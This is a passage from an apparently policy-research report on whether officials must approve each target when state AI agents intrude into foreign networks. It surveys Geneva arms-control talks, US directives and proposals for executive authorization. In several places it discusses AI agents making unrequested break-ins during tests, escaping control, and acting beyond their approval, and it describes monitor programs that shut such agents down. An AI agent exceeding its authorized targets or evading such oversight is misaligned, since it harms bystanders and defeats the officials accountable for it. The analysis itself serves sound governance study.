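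That purpose makes human control a means of obeying the law of war. The ICRC and the campaigners wanted more. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, along with the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. An earlier version, summarized in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, included an outright ban on using these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgment.

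Governments also interpret the adopted words differently. Before the adoption, Turkey stated that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase, according to another United Nations transcript. In Turkey's view, a weapon may also perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorized beforehand. If drafters copied the Geneva wording into a cyber rule, any state could adopt Turkey's reading, under which a broad standing approval would satisfy the rule.

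The United States praised the paragraphs on human judgment but said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies. It asked for a mandate of several years and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods.

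By September, 76 states supported a treaty, including a majority of the convention's parties. Austria, one of the most active supporters, argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve any of the open issues. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and its allies asked for one year of negotiations on a protocol that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest.

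The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asked states to restrict the remaining systems to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. In December, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, argued again for banning weapons that target people.

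The convention's Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November, ended in a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and asks it to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

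Whatever the group produces by 2028 will apply to few intrusions. The convention covers armed conflict, and an agent that reads a ministry's email does not engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. The boundary is less clear for operations that support physical attacks. Sari points out that the agreed description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a combination of components can do, so sensors and analysis software in a military network might count as parts of one. On that reading, an agent that broke into an air defense network and passed the launchers' positions to an autonomous missile system could also be part of a weapon.

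In den Bosch recorded an understanding about groups of targets in the Geneva work that would help clarify what counts as a target. Under it, the people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they picked out a specific group, such as one particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is choosing the targets. The same test works for networks. An official who approves 20 named servers has selected the targets, but one who approves "the energy sector" has left the selection to the agent.

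### The law that covers most intrusions

The law of armed conflict applies when states, or a state and an organized armed group, are fighting. Russia's operations against Ukraine fall under it. The GTG-1002 campaign did not, because China was not in an armed conflict with the states whose companies and agencies the campaign entered. A destructive enough cyber operation might start an armed conflict by itself, but no government is known to have treated one that way.

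In peacetime, other rules apply to a state's cyber intrusions. The UN Charter forbids the use of force, which could include a cyber operation that caused death or destruction on the scale of a bombing. The principle of non-intervention forbids states to coerce one another in matters that each may decide for itself, such as elections or economic policy. Switching off a country's power until it changed its vote on a treaty would probably violate this principle. Copying a trade ministry's negotiating papers would not, because it does not force the ministry to do anything.

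Governments disagree most about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Britain said in 2018 that it did not see sovereignty as a separate rule that forbids cyber intrusions. France said in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French systems can violate French sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024, calling any unauthorized access by a state to networks on another state's territory unlawful. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited center, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used may.

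None of these peacetime rules depends on whether a person or a machine chose the target. They concern what the state did and what happened as a result. If an army's agent shuts down a foreign dam without approval, the state is responsible, just as it would be if a general had given the order. The law of war gives advocates of human control a stronger argument, because its main provision on precautions imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC reads such duties as requiring human judgment.

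In Geneva, even states that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons could accept a sentence about human judgment, because they could read it as restating the law of war. No equivalent obligation exists in peacetime, so anyone drafting a human-control rule for intrusions would be asking states to accept a new commitment.

Requiring an official to approve entry into each foreign network could also suggest that approved intrusions are permissible, which the African Union rejects. Drafters could add a clause stating that human approval does not make an intrusion lawful. The law of war has long worked similarly, regulating how armies fight regardless of whether either side should have gone to war.

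### Targeting law and unpredictability

The argument from the law of targeting applies to some, but not all, cyber operations in wartime. The main rules protect civilians from "attacks". An operation that destroys equipment is an attack, but lawyers disagree about one that only disables a system or deletes data, and copying data is not an attack. The rules behind the human-control argument therefore largely do not cover an agent that spies on an enemy army during a war. Militaries still have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in operations that are not attacks.

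Where targeting rules do apply, they are harder to follow on networks. The ICRC prefers to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, because their status is stable. Other objects become military objectives through use, and this can change quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. The status of many useful cyber targets can change in the same way. An army may rent space on a commercial server that also holds a hospital's records, then move its data elsewhere a week later. If states applied the ICRC's restriction to AI agents, an agent could attack an air defense computer but not the commercial systems on which armies often rely.

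The human fail-safe would also serve a different purpose in cyber operations. A person watching a drone's video may see a child the software has missed, but an officer reviewing a cyber agent's work usually sees only some of the file names and network addresses the agent saw. The officer's advantage is knowing things the network does not contain, such as that an ally owns the building or that a peace conference starts on Monday. The fail-safe argument therefore supports human control over cyber targets mainly for decisions that depend on such knowledge.

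Unpredictability is a stronger reason for control in cyber operations than for most weapons. The ICRC wanted to ban weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. A shell's effects are confined to a radius, but software can copy itself and spread through systems that civilians share with the target, often into countries that have no part in the dispute. Each copy can cause harm again without using up ammunition. NotPetya made no complex choices, yet it caused damage in 65 countries. An AI agent's choices would add another source of unpredictability to the ordinary risk that malware spreads.

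The target also has more influence over an agent than it would over a missile. An agent learns about its surroundings by reading the defender's systems, and the defender can plant false information there. Gisel warns that a soldier may surrender between a weapon's activation and its attack, and that the weapon may not detect it. Networks also change, so an agent that waits inside one for months may act on an approval based on outdated facts.

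There are two reasons for caution about this argument. First, many cyber effects can be reversed by restoring data from backups or restarting systems, whereas death is irreversible. Second, approval does not make an agent more predictable. An official who signs an order in January knows no more than the agent does about what it will find in March. Unpredictability is therefore at least as strong a reason for technical limits, such as a fixed list of targets and an expiry date, as it is for requiring a person's consent. Human control adds to these limits only if the agent must stop and ask when it meets a situation the official did not foresee.

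### Accountability and dignity

The accountability gap is different for cyber operations that kill nobody. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about war crimes for which no court can hold a person responsible. Most intrusions are not war crimes or any other international crime, so there is little accountability under international criminal law to lose. The victim's country may charge foreign hackers under domestic law, but it rarely catches them.

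In practice, governments hold each other responsible politically, through accusations, sanctions and retaliation. The main concern here is that a state could disown what its AI agent did. States already deny their cyber operations, and AI agents would give them a new excuse. A government caught in a rival's power grid could say that it authorized only espionage and that the agent went further on its own. The excuse should fail in law, because a state is responsible for the people and tools it uses, even when its officials exceed their orders. It could still work politically, since the victim cannot tell whether the claim is true and might accept it to avoid a crisis.

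A named approver reduces this problem inside the government. If an identified official must authorize every new target, that official is responsible for each approved intrusion, and any unapproved intrusion is a breach for which someone must answer. In one respect, the argument is stronger for intrusions than for many weapons, because a secret intrusion may have no outside witnesses and the approval may be the only evidence of who decided. Most missile strikes leave visible damage, and journalists and prosecutors can often establish who fired. However, the approval does little for the foreign victim as long as it stays secret.

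The dignity argument is much weaker for cyber operations. Gisel describes an autonomous weapon that targets people as reducing them to data, with a machine process finally deciding who lives and who dies. An agent that copies trade papers makes no such decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini's broader version of the argument also covers property, so it would apply to an agent that decided to wipe a company's files in wartime. But few people would say the owner's dignity depended on whether a person or a program chose the files.

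The dignity argument objects to a machine picking out a particular person to kill, so it fits even deadly cyber operations poorly. If an agent cuts the electricity to a city in winter and some patients die, it has caused deaths without selecting who would die. The case for human control over such an operation is very strong, but it rests on the number of people at risk and the chance of war.

Espionage against individuals comes closer to the original concern about autonomous weapons. A security service could instruct an agent to search the phones of exiled dissidents and decide whose contacts to investigate next. The agent would then be sorting people by their data, and those it picked could be arrested or worse. On a related point, the ICRC thinks police use of autonomous weapons would probably be incompatible with human rights law. A rule that covered only damage to infrastructure would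 miss such espionage, because the harm comes later and people carry it out.

### The case against asking how much control

Some lawyers think the debate starts from the wrong question. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that focusing on the amount of human control distracts from what matters, which is whether an autonomous system can select and attack targets lawfully. He wrote the article for a project on autonomous cyber capabilities at NATO's cyber defense center, so he had network operations in mind as well as drones.

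Jensen argues that the rules on precautions in attack require an analysis, such as checking that a target is military and weighing the expected civilian harm, but do not say that a human must do it. In his view, if a machine can one day do the analysis as well as a person or better, insisting on a person would protect nobody. He quotes the scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who holds that the human-centered approach is a product of the law's history and that states are free to change that approach. Jensen also cites a British argument that a separate rule on human control is unnecessary because the law already bans any weapon that cannot meet its standards.

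The ICRC disagrees, and its position expressly covers cyber weapons. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it says that judgments about civilians and proportionality depend on context, and that any AI system used in an attack must enable combatants to make those judgments. Jensen replied that states had not accepted this reading. The 2026 report weakens his reply, because states agreed by consensus that control and human judgment support compliance with the law. But Turkey's reservation shows that some states still deny that this adds a new legal requirement, so the question remains open.

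Jensen's argument is persuasive when applied to cyber operations. Software may be better than a tired officer at reading thousands of configuration files to determine whether a server supports a hospital. Requiring an officer to sign off on each finding could make mistakes more common, especially if the officer had no time to check. A state that followed Jensen's approach would test its agents thoroughly and trust the ones that performed well.

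The unrequested break-ins during the security tests of summer 2026 give reason to doubt that agents have reached this standard. Agents may well improve, and an argument based on their present failures would then no longer hold. Jensen's argument also excludes weapons with what he calls cognition, and this exclusion may cover present AI agents because they plan and reason over many steps.

A more lasting objection is that Jensen's test is about whether the operation is legal, and much of the danger in cyber operations comes from acts that may be legal. An agent that enters another country's nuclear command network only to read it might break no rule that the government using it recognizes. The other country could still interpret the intrusion as the start of an attack and prepare to respond. Whether to run that risk is a decision about war and peace that citizens expect their leaders to make,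 however well the agent understands the law.

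## Existing rules and proposals for state cyber agents

In peacetime, a state bears the same legal responsibility for an intrusion whether a person or a machine chose the target. A duty to involve a person therefore has to come from a government's own policy or a promise between governments. Several such texts exist, but most were written for drones, human hackers or nuclear war. Rules written specifically for AI agents in foreign networks come mostly from researchers, who have no authority to make states follow them.

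### The American directive and its cyber exemption

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy of the same name. It binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the department's agencies, including the NSA. It does not bind the CIA or private companies, though it affects companies that build weapons for the department.

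The directive requires human decisions at several points in a weapon's life. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. If engineers later change its algorithms substantially, or commanders want to use it against very different targets, the weapon needs both approvals again. Its design must allow the "appropriate" human judgment that American diplomats also defended in Geneva. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its users intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further operator input before continuing.

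That last requirement is the most useful part of the directive for drafting a rule on intrusions, because it is in effect an escalation rule. It also suits a weapon that is out of contact with its operators, since the weapon can break off without contacting them.

Weapons exempt from the senior approvals include those that engage only targets an operator has selected, supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

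The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as did the 2012 version. None of the directive's rules apply to these capabilities, including the senior approvals, the testing standards and the requirement to design for human judgment.

The directive gives no reason for the exclusion. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, gave one in his book *Army of None* (2018). He wrote that the drafters considered autonomous cyber weapons important, but that a policy on autonomy was already hard to get through the Pentagon, and adding cyber operations would have involved so many more offices that the effort might have failed.

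This reason is less convincing for 2023, when the department was revising an established policy and NotPetya had already shown what self-spreading software could do. Officials may also have thought that cyber operations already had an adequate approval process. But that process covers whether to carry out an operation, while the directive covers how independent a weapon may be. A commander could get permission to enter a network without anyone senior considering how much the agent would decide once inside.

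If the Pentagon deleted the exemption, an agent like the one the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE would probably need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, and it would have to stop when it could no longer keep to its users' intentions. But officials might argue that an agent that only disables computers needs no senior approval, because it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive would probably still not cover an agent that only spies, because it applies to weapon systems and reading a ministry's email is not a use of force.

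Nobody outside the department enforces the directive. Officials must document why a weapon does not need senior review, and the department's lawyers review the legality of weapons that do need it. A deputy secretary can rewrite the directive, as one did in 2023.

### The 2026 update and the direction of American policy

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, until early September to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether the department has issued it since, or whether a new version keeps the cyber exemption.

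The memorandum does not mention the exemption, but it gives some indication of what the administration wants. AI systems must respect the chain of command and be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition describes supervision rather than approval. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties, a duty that protects Americans but gives foreign network owners no say.

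Another provision now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. This weakens the one outside limit that existed in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons. A provider could still refuse to sell, but would find it much harder to withdraw a model from an operation it objected to.

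Unlike the directive, the memorandum covers all the intelligence agencies. It requires a separate policy on how national security systems use AI, along with a classified annex, within the same 90 days. Either document could include a rule on human approval for cyber agents. A rule in the annex could bind American operators, but it would not reassure foreign governments because they could not read it.

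The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV, reports that under current practice, as the doctrine describes it, a human starts each action, but that the doctrine envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be accurate, since the controversial passages are in a chapter about the future.

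Even an update that covered cyber agents would need clearer terms. The 2023 directive uses much the same test as In den Bosch's understanding in Geneva, and counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has chosen a "specific target group". An article in Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends drones after a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks. The same question could arise for an agent if the army whose server it was sent to enter had moved its data to a commercial provider. According to the article, it is also unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out many steps fit into the directive's categories.

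Human control may also depend on how a military chooses to use a weapon. The same article describes Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as able to complete a mission while an operator supervises. In 2023 its chief executive said that an operator had to approve each engagement. The drone could in principle act more autonomously than this practice allowed, and an order could change the practice without changing the drone. An AI agent is at least as easy to reconfigure, so testing the software would not establish how much its operators had let it decide in past operations.

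Congress could make human control harder to abandon by writing it into law, which the Pentagon could not repeal as it can its own directive. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills in June 2026, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. Together they aim to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the US military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November. Whether Kelly's bills would cover an agent in a foreign network depends on how they define the systems they regulate. A bill that copied the directive's definitions could also copy its exemption.

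### What Trump and Xi agreed

The understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi is wider than any American policy in that it involves a rival. But the public knows its content mainly from one television interview that Treasury Secretary Bessent gave on 20 November 2026. According to The Straits Times, he described it in three ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

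The three versions would constrain an AI agent differently. Under the broadest, an army's agent could not choose even a minor target in a foreign network without involving a person. The second would let the agent make small decisions by itself. The third covers only the launch, so a general could approve an operation and leave an agent to choose all its targets afterwards. None of them defines "involved". A person who reads a report of the agent's choices is involved in some sense, even if the agent has already acted on them.

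No written statement contains the agreement between Trump and Xi on human control over military AI. Trump, Xi and President Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but the line that News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes from it is about nuclear war. In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this narrow commitment in its published account of their meeting. Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent did not make clear whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks. Trump referred to "joint guardrails", according to Frudd, and the White House did not answer a request for more detail.

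Nothing public shows that the understanding covers intrusions, and Bessent's remarks suggest he was not thinking of them. In the same interview he discussed AI-driven cyberattacks, which he blamed on Chinese models, and said the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He presented this as part of the technology race and said the agreement on military operations had nothing to do with competition. He also described the agreement in military terms, but the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, carries out much of China's cyber espionage. Even a strict reading of "military decisions" could therefore miss much of the activity that worries Washington.

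The agreement could still develop. According to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story in Mint, Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China and has already worked with Vice Premier He Lifeng on a dialogue about AI threats. TechRadar reports that the governments have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. If those talks take place, negotiators could ask whether entering a power company's network counts as a major military action. If they decided that it does, Bessent's phrase would become something close to a human-control rule for the most dangerous intrusions.

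### Rules for cyber operations that predate agents

In 2015, UN experts agreed on 11 norms that cover cyber operations, and the General Assembly has called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. Under others, states should not harm the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents or knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The norms do not mention who must decide on a target, so a state could leave every choice to an agent and still comply, as long as the agent avoided what the norms protect.

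However, the word "intentionally" strengthens the excuse that an agent acted on its own. A state whose agent shut down a substation while spying could say that it did not intend the damage and so did not breach the norm. States could close this gap by interpreting the norm to require a person's approval for any action likely to affect critical infrastructure. This would be easier than agreeing on a new norm.

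No body judges whether a state has complied with the norms. The UN working group that finished in July 2025 agreed to continue its discussions in a permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism. States can regularly propose interpretations of the norms there, but the forum works by consensus, so a state that wants its agents free to act can block any change.

The August 2026 US memorandum on private companies comes closer to requiring authorization by an official. The Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve a company's operation against a foreign criminal group, but the company may then give the work to AI agents. Because criminals often use other people's machines, an agent may find the group's files on a server that belongs to a hospital or a university. A human-control rule would have to require the agent to ask the company, and the company to ask the departments,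 before the agent entered that server.

The chain of responsibility is longer than in a military operation, and a mistake could have effects far beyond the criminal group. A Just Security article on such partnerships warns that agents that escape control while operating against real targets could cause damage elsewhere, interfere with other American cyber operations, or even set off a military confrontation. A foreign government would probably blame Washington for the actions of an approved company. Under the law of state responsibility, it would often be right, because a state is responsible for private parties who act on its instructions. The departments can presumably withdraw approval from a company that breaks its conditions, but that would do little for the foreign owner of a damaged server.

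### The case for executive approval

The most detailed proposal for AI agents comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its paper *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, considers future agents that could run complex campaigns for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, and do so at the level of sophisticated criminal groups or possibly intelligence agencies. It gives 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents become feasible, assuming that AI's cyber abilities keep doubling about every eight months. Faster progress would bring the date forward.

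They propose that a president, a minister or a similarly senior official authorize each high-risk offensive operation. They do not propose a ban. They argue that governments would want such agents for spying and for disrupting illicit weapons programs, and that states have already failed to ban autonomous weapons after a long debate. Their model is American covert action, which the President normally has to authorize and which congressional committees oversee. Those committees would receive classified briefings and annual reports on the agents, and could use their control over budgets.

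The official would need to see a documented risk assessment before approving an operation. Ee and colleagues suggest borrowing the assurance case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here it would have to show that technical safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of losing control of the agent, and that the operation complies with the applicable law. Someone would therefore have to write down, before launch, why they expected to be able to stop the agent, which would be an improvement on an order that only names an objective.

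The proposal is less exact about decisions after launch. A minister who authorizes an operation against an enemy's air defenses may not have chosen which computers the agent will enter to reach them. Ee and colleagues leave this to operational guidelines that each agency would write. They suggest, for example, that any agent sent to destroy physical systems should always have a human supervisor who can stop it immediately. The agent could still select targets by itself. The proposal also lets governments define "high-risk", and a government might decide that copying a trade ministry's email was low-risk and did not need a minister's approval.

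They expect state operators to send agents out with little or no contact to keep operations hidden, which would make most human supervision infeasible. They propose instead that a second program travel with the agent, watch it for abnormal behavior and shut it down if necessary. They would set this program to stop the agent too often rather than too rarely, even if missions fail as a result. They acknowledge that many of these safeguards are immature or untested, and conclude that states probably cannot justify using such agents in high-risk cases unless the standards are met.

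These positions are compatible if states accept that an agent must stay in contact to destroy physical equipment. An agent that must stay silent could not have that mission. It is less clear how the proposal would treat the ECHOTRIBBLE design, in which an agent may disable a computer or delete what is on it while hiding its transmissions. A government could say that this destroys nothing physical, even though the computer would be useless to its owner.

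### Targets that agents should leave alone

In their discussion of international rules, Ee and colleagues also say states should at a minimum commit not to use autonomous agents against critical infrastructure or civilian targets, including hospitals, energy grids and nuclear command systems. Their closing recommendations are milder. States would affirm that existing laws and norms protecting infrastructure and civilians apply equally to agents, and would also commit to keeping agents out of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The difference matters because the law of war sometimes allows an attack on a power grid, which the first proposal would still forbid agents to carry out.

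Nuclear systems receive special treatment because a government might mistake an intrusion for the start of a nuclear strike and have very little time to decide how to respond. Sisson's proposal for the United States and China, however, would allow an AI-enabled attack on these systems if a human initiated it. An outright ban on agents is safer, because human approval does not reassure a government that cannot see it. The ban would also be easier to apply after the fact, because investigators would need to establish that an agent had entered a nuclear command system, but not who had authorized it.

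Neither rule fully deals with accidents. Military networks often share equipment and connections with civilian ones, and an agent may not recognize that a communications system also carries nuclear orders. Officials would have to identify such connections before launch, but their intelligence about a rival's most secret networks is likely to be incomplete. The ban therefore needs a cautious rule about nearby systems, or a requirement that the agent stop when it cannot identify what it has reached.

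Ee and colleagues also ask what a state owes when its agent causes damage that nobody could foresee, a question that human authorization alone does not answer. The duty of due diligence under international law requires states to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, so a state that had done so might owe nothing. The researchers ask governments to consider strict liability for high-risk operations, which would make the state responsible even if its officials had done everything properly. This would remove much of the incentive to leave dangerous decisions to an agent and then plead ignorance. It would also give approving officials a reason to limit an agent's scope more tightly, since their government would be liable for unforeseen damage.

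The proposal's measures for checking compliance are mostly domestic. Developers would keep logs that establish what an agent is and who has handled it, and staff would have protected channels for reporting abnormal behavior. States would also share protocols for reporting agents that had escaped control. An inspector general could use the logs to find out whether an agency had followed its orders, but a rival government would have to take that agency's word. The proposal says states could develop "verification norms" in existing international institutions, and suggests that direct talks beginning with the United States and China may be more productive than UN negotiations.

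### Lawyers, defenders and the limits of approval

A legal analysis from the Australian Army Research Centre raises fewer concerns about planned offensive operations. It treats autonomous cyber capabilities as tools that people use, and judges their legality mainly by the nature and extent of their effects in other states. It argues that people planning an operation generally know the expected effects in advance and can design the tool to keep them lawful. It raises more concerns about automatic "hack-backs", in which a defensive system strikes at the apparent source of an attack in another country. To do this lawfully, the system would have to make complex legal and factual assessments by itself, presumably including whether it had found the right source.

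On this view, an automatic response abroad needs a person's approval more than a carefully planned attack does, which would reverse a common assumption about where human control is most necessary. Directive 3000.09 relaxes its approval requirements for supervised weapons that defend a base, because a missile flying toward the base is clearly hostile and leaves little time to respond. A cyber defender also has little time, but the machine that appears to be attacking may belong to an innocent company whose systems the real attacker has taken over. Automatic defense on the defender's own network can still do without a person's approval for each action.

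The relaxed view of planned attacks depends on operators being able to foresee the effects. It works well for a tool with a target as narrowly defined as Stuxnet's, but operators can foresee much less when an agent receives only a goal and chooses how to reach it.

Work on defensive agents offers a partial solution. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) examine AI systems that defend energy networks faster than any person can follow, and argue that existing rules assume a human at the center of each decision. Their four principles include autonomy bounded by human judgment and explicit thresholds at which a person must step in. They designed these principles for defenders, who can keep in contact with their own systems. An offensive agent could follow the same thresholds, but it would have to stop if it reached one in a foreign network and could not contact anyone.

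Some researchers focus less on authorization than on limiting damage. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argue that autonomous AI cyber weapons create a credible route to catastrophe. They propose political measures, the use of AI for defense, and "analogue resilience", which broadly means keeping essential services able to run without vulnerable digital systems. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records for a week is safer whether or not the attacking government requires human approval for its operations. Unlike rules that rely on internal approval, these defenses do not depend on a rival's honesty. But they cannot replace a human-control rule, because they do little about espionage or the risk that a government mistakes an intrusion for the start of a war.

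The table compares the texts that address, or could be read to address, an AI-run intrusion.

| Text and status | Who selects targets | Escalation | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, US policy in force from 2023; update ordered in 2026 | Requires "appropriate" human judgment for weapons, but exempts cyber capabilities | A weapon must stop or ask an operator if it cannot keep to its users' intentions; cyber capabilities exempt | Internal approvals and records |
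| US memorandum on national security AI, June 2026 | No specific rule; orders new policies, one of them classified | Requires the ability to monitor systems and correct them | Internal oversight |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026, unwritten | A human "involved" in military decisions; no mention of cyber targets | One version covers only the launch of a major operation | None announced |
| UN norms of 2015, voluntary | No human decision required; some targets protected | Asks states not to intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law | No body judges compliance |
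| US memorandum on private companies, August 2026 | Two departments approve companies' operations against foreign criminal groups | Unclear whether an agent that reaches a new owner's system must seek fresh approval | Government oversight of approved companies |
| Sisson's proposal for the United States and China | Only humans may initiate AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command or strategic infrastructure | Does not clearly cover spying that turns into disruption | No agreed way to show who initiated an attack |
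| Ee and colleagues, proposal | Senior official authorizes high-risk operations; nuclear command systems off limits to agents | Human supervision for destruction of physical systems; automatic shutdown if the agent behaves abnormally | Risk assessments, logs and legislative oversight; international verification left for later |
| Yazdinejad and colleagues, proposal for defensive systems | Autonomy bounded by human judgment | Explicit thresholds at which a person must step in | Not designed for proving restraint to a rival |

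## Deciding which targets and escalations need a person's approval

A rule that requires a person to approve each target has to define what counts as one target. The definition is fairly obvious for a bridge or a tank. On a network, the same operation can count as having one target or several thousand, and both the burden of the rule and the protection it gives depend on the definition.

### What counts as one target

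In the earlier example, a minister wants to learn another government's position before a trade negotiation. The broadest approval would name the state and let agents enter any system that belongs to its government. The minister would sign once, and the agents could then move from the trade ministry to the tax office or the air force without asking, though they would have to stay out of other countries' systems. It would also be unclear whether the government includes the state railway or the private company that runs the ministry's email.

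The American memorandum of August 2026 on private companies has a similar problem, because it defines its targets as a category. Companies may operate against foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans, unless a group is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. According to Just Security, officials assume a group is a permissible target unless the intelligence agencies produce clear evidence that it is linked to a government. That may work while officials consider one group at a time, but an agent applying the same presumption would treat a lack of evidence as permission to operate against a group.

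An approval could instead name organizations. A minister knows what the trade ministry is, and a lawyer can check whether it is a proper target. An agent that moves from one organization to another also usually creates a new victim, with people who will complain about the intrusion and perhaps a government that will retaliate for it. But a village school and a national health service would each count as one organization, despite their enormous difference in size. The boundary is also harder to draw when the ministry keeps its files on a commercial provider's servers. A sensible rule would let the agent into the part that the ministry rents and treat the provider's own systems and its other customers' files as new targets.

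Approving targets machine by machine is more exact and leaves little to the agent's judgment. However, an official cannot weigh the political risk of entering "server 114" and would have to trust whoever wrote the list. Machines also change owners and uses, and an agent working through an ordinary office network may need approval for hundreds of them.

Approving access one account at a time suits spying on people, because the harm falls on the person whose mailbox the agent reads. Permission to read a negotiator's mail would not cover her assistant's. But an administrator's account may give the agent access to the whole network, so the approval would have to limit what the agent does with it.

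Finally, an approval could name a class of data, such as papers about tariffs. This protects bystanders whose private letters are in the same mailbox. But it does not limit which systems the agent enters, and the agent must often open a document to find out whether it belongs to the class.

Requiring approval for each organization, with the narrower units as limits inside it, is probably the most practical arrangement. The minister's approval would let agents enter the trade ministry, read the negotiating team's accounts and copy only tariff papers. The minister would make one decision for each organization, and ordinary software could partly enforce the limits.

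Armies already combine broad and narrow decisions when they choose physical targets. Under the NATO procedure described in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), political leaders decide which kinds of target planners may consider, and planners mark sensitive ones for higher approval. Staff then check each target and put it on a general, restricted or no-strike list. Just before an attack, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one their superiors approved. Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to that object, so a commander who approves only a category before launch has not fully met the duty.

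This duty applies to attacks in war, but the procedure would suit intrusions too. Officials could list the organizations that agents may enter, those they must ask about first, and those they must never enter. Agents should also ask before entering any organization that isn't listed. On arrival, the agent should confirm that the network still belongs to the listed organization, since companies merge and sell parts of their networks.

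### What makes an agent act

The agent acts on its own reading of the instructions, however carefully officials write the list. A useful idea from the weapons debate is the target profile, which Richard Moyes defines in a 2019 paper for Article 36 as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than about 10 kilograms presses on it. Its designers intend it for soldiers, but a child, a cow or a car also fits the profile. Moyes concludes that a commander must know everything that fits the profile, including things that nobody wants to hit.

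For an AI agent, the equivalent is the set of conditions under which it will enter a system, copy data or change something without asking anyone. Suppose an official approves entry to "servers that hold the other side's customs forecasts". The official means the ministry, but a freight company, a bank and a university economist may hold the same forecasts. Staff could find such cases by testing the agent on a simulated network that includes bystanders, then show the official which systems it entered when they request approval.

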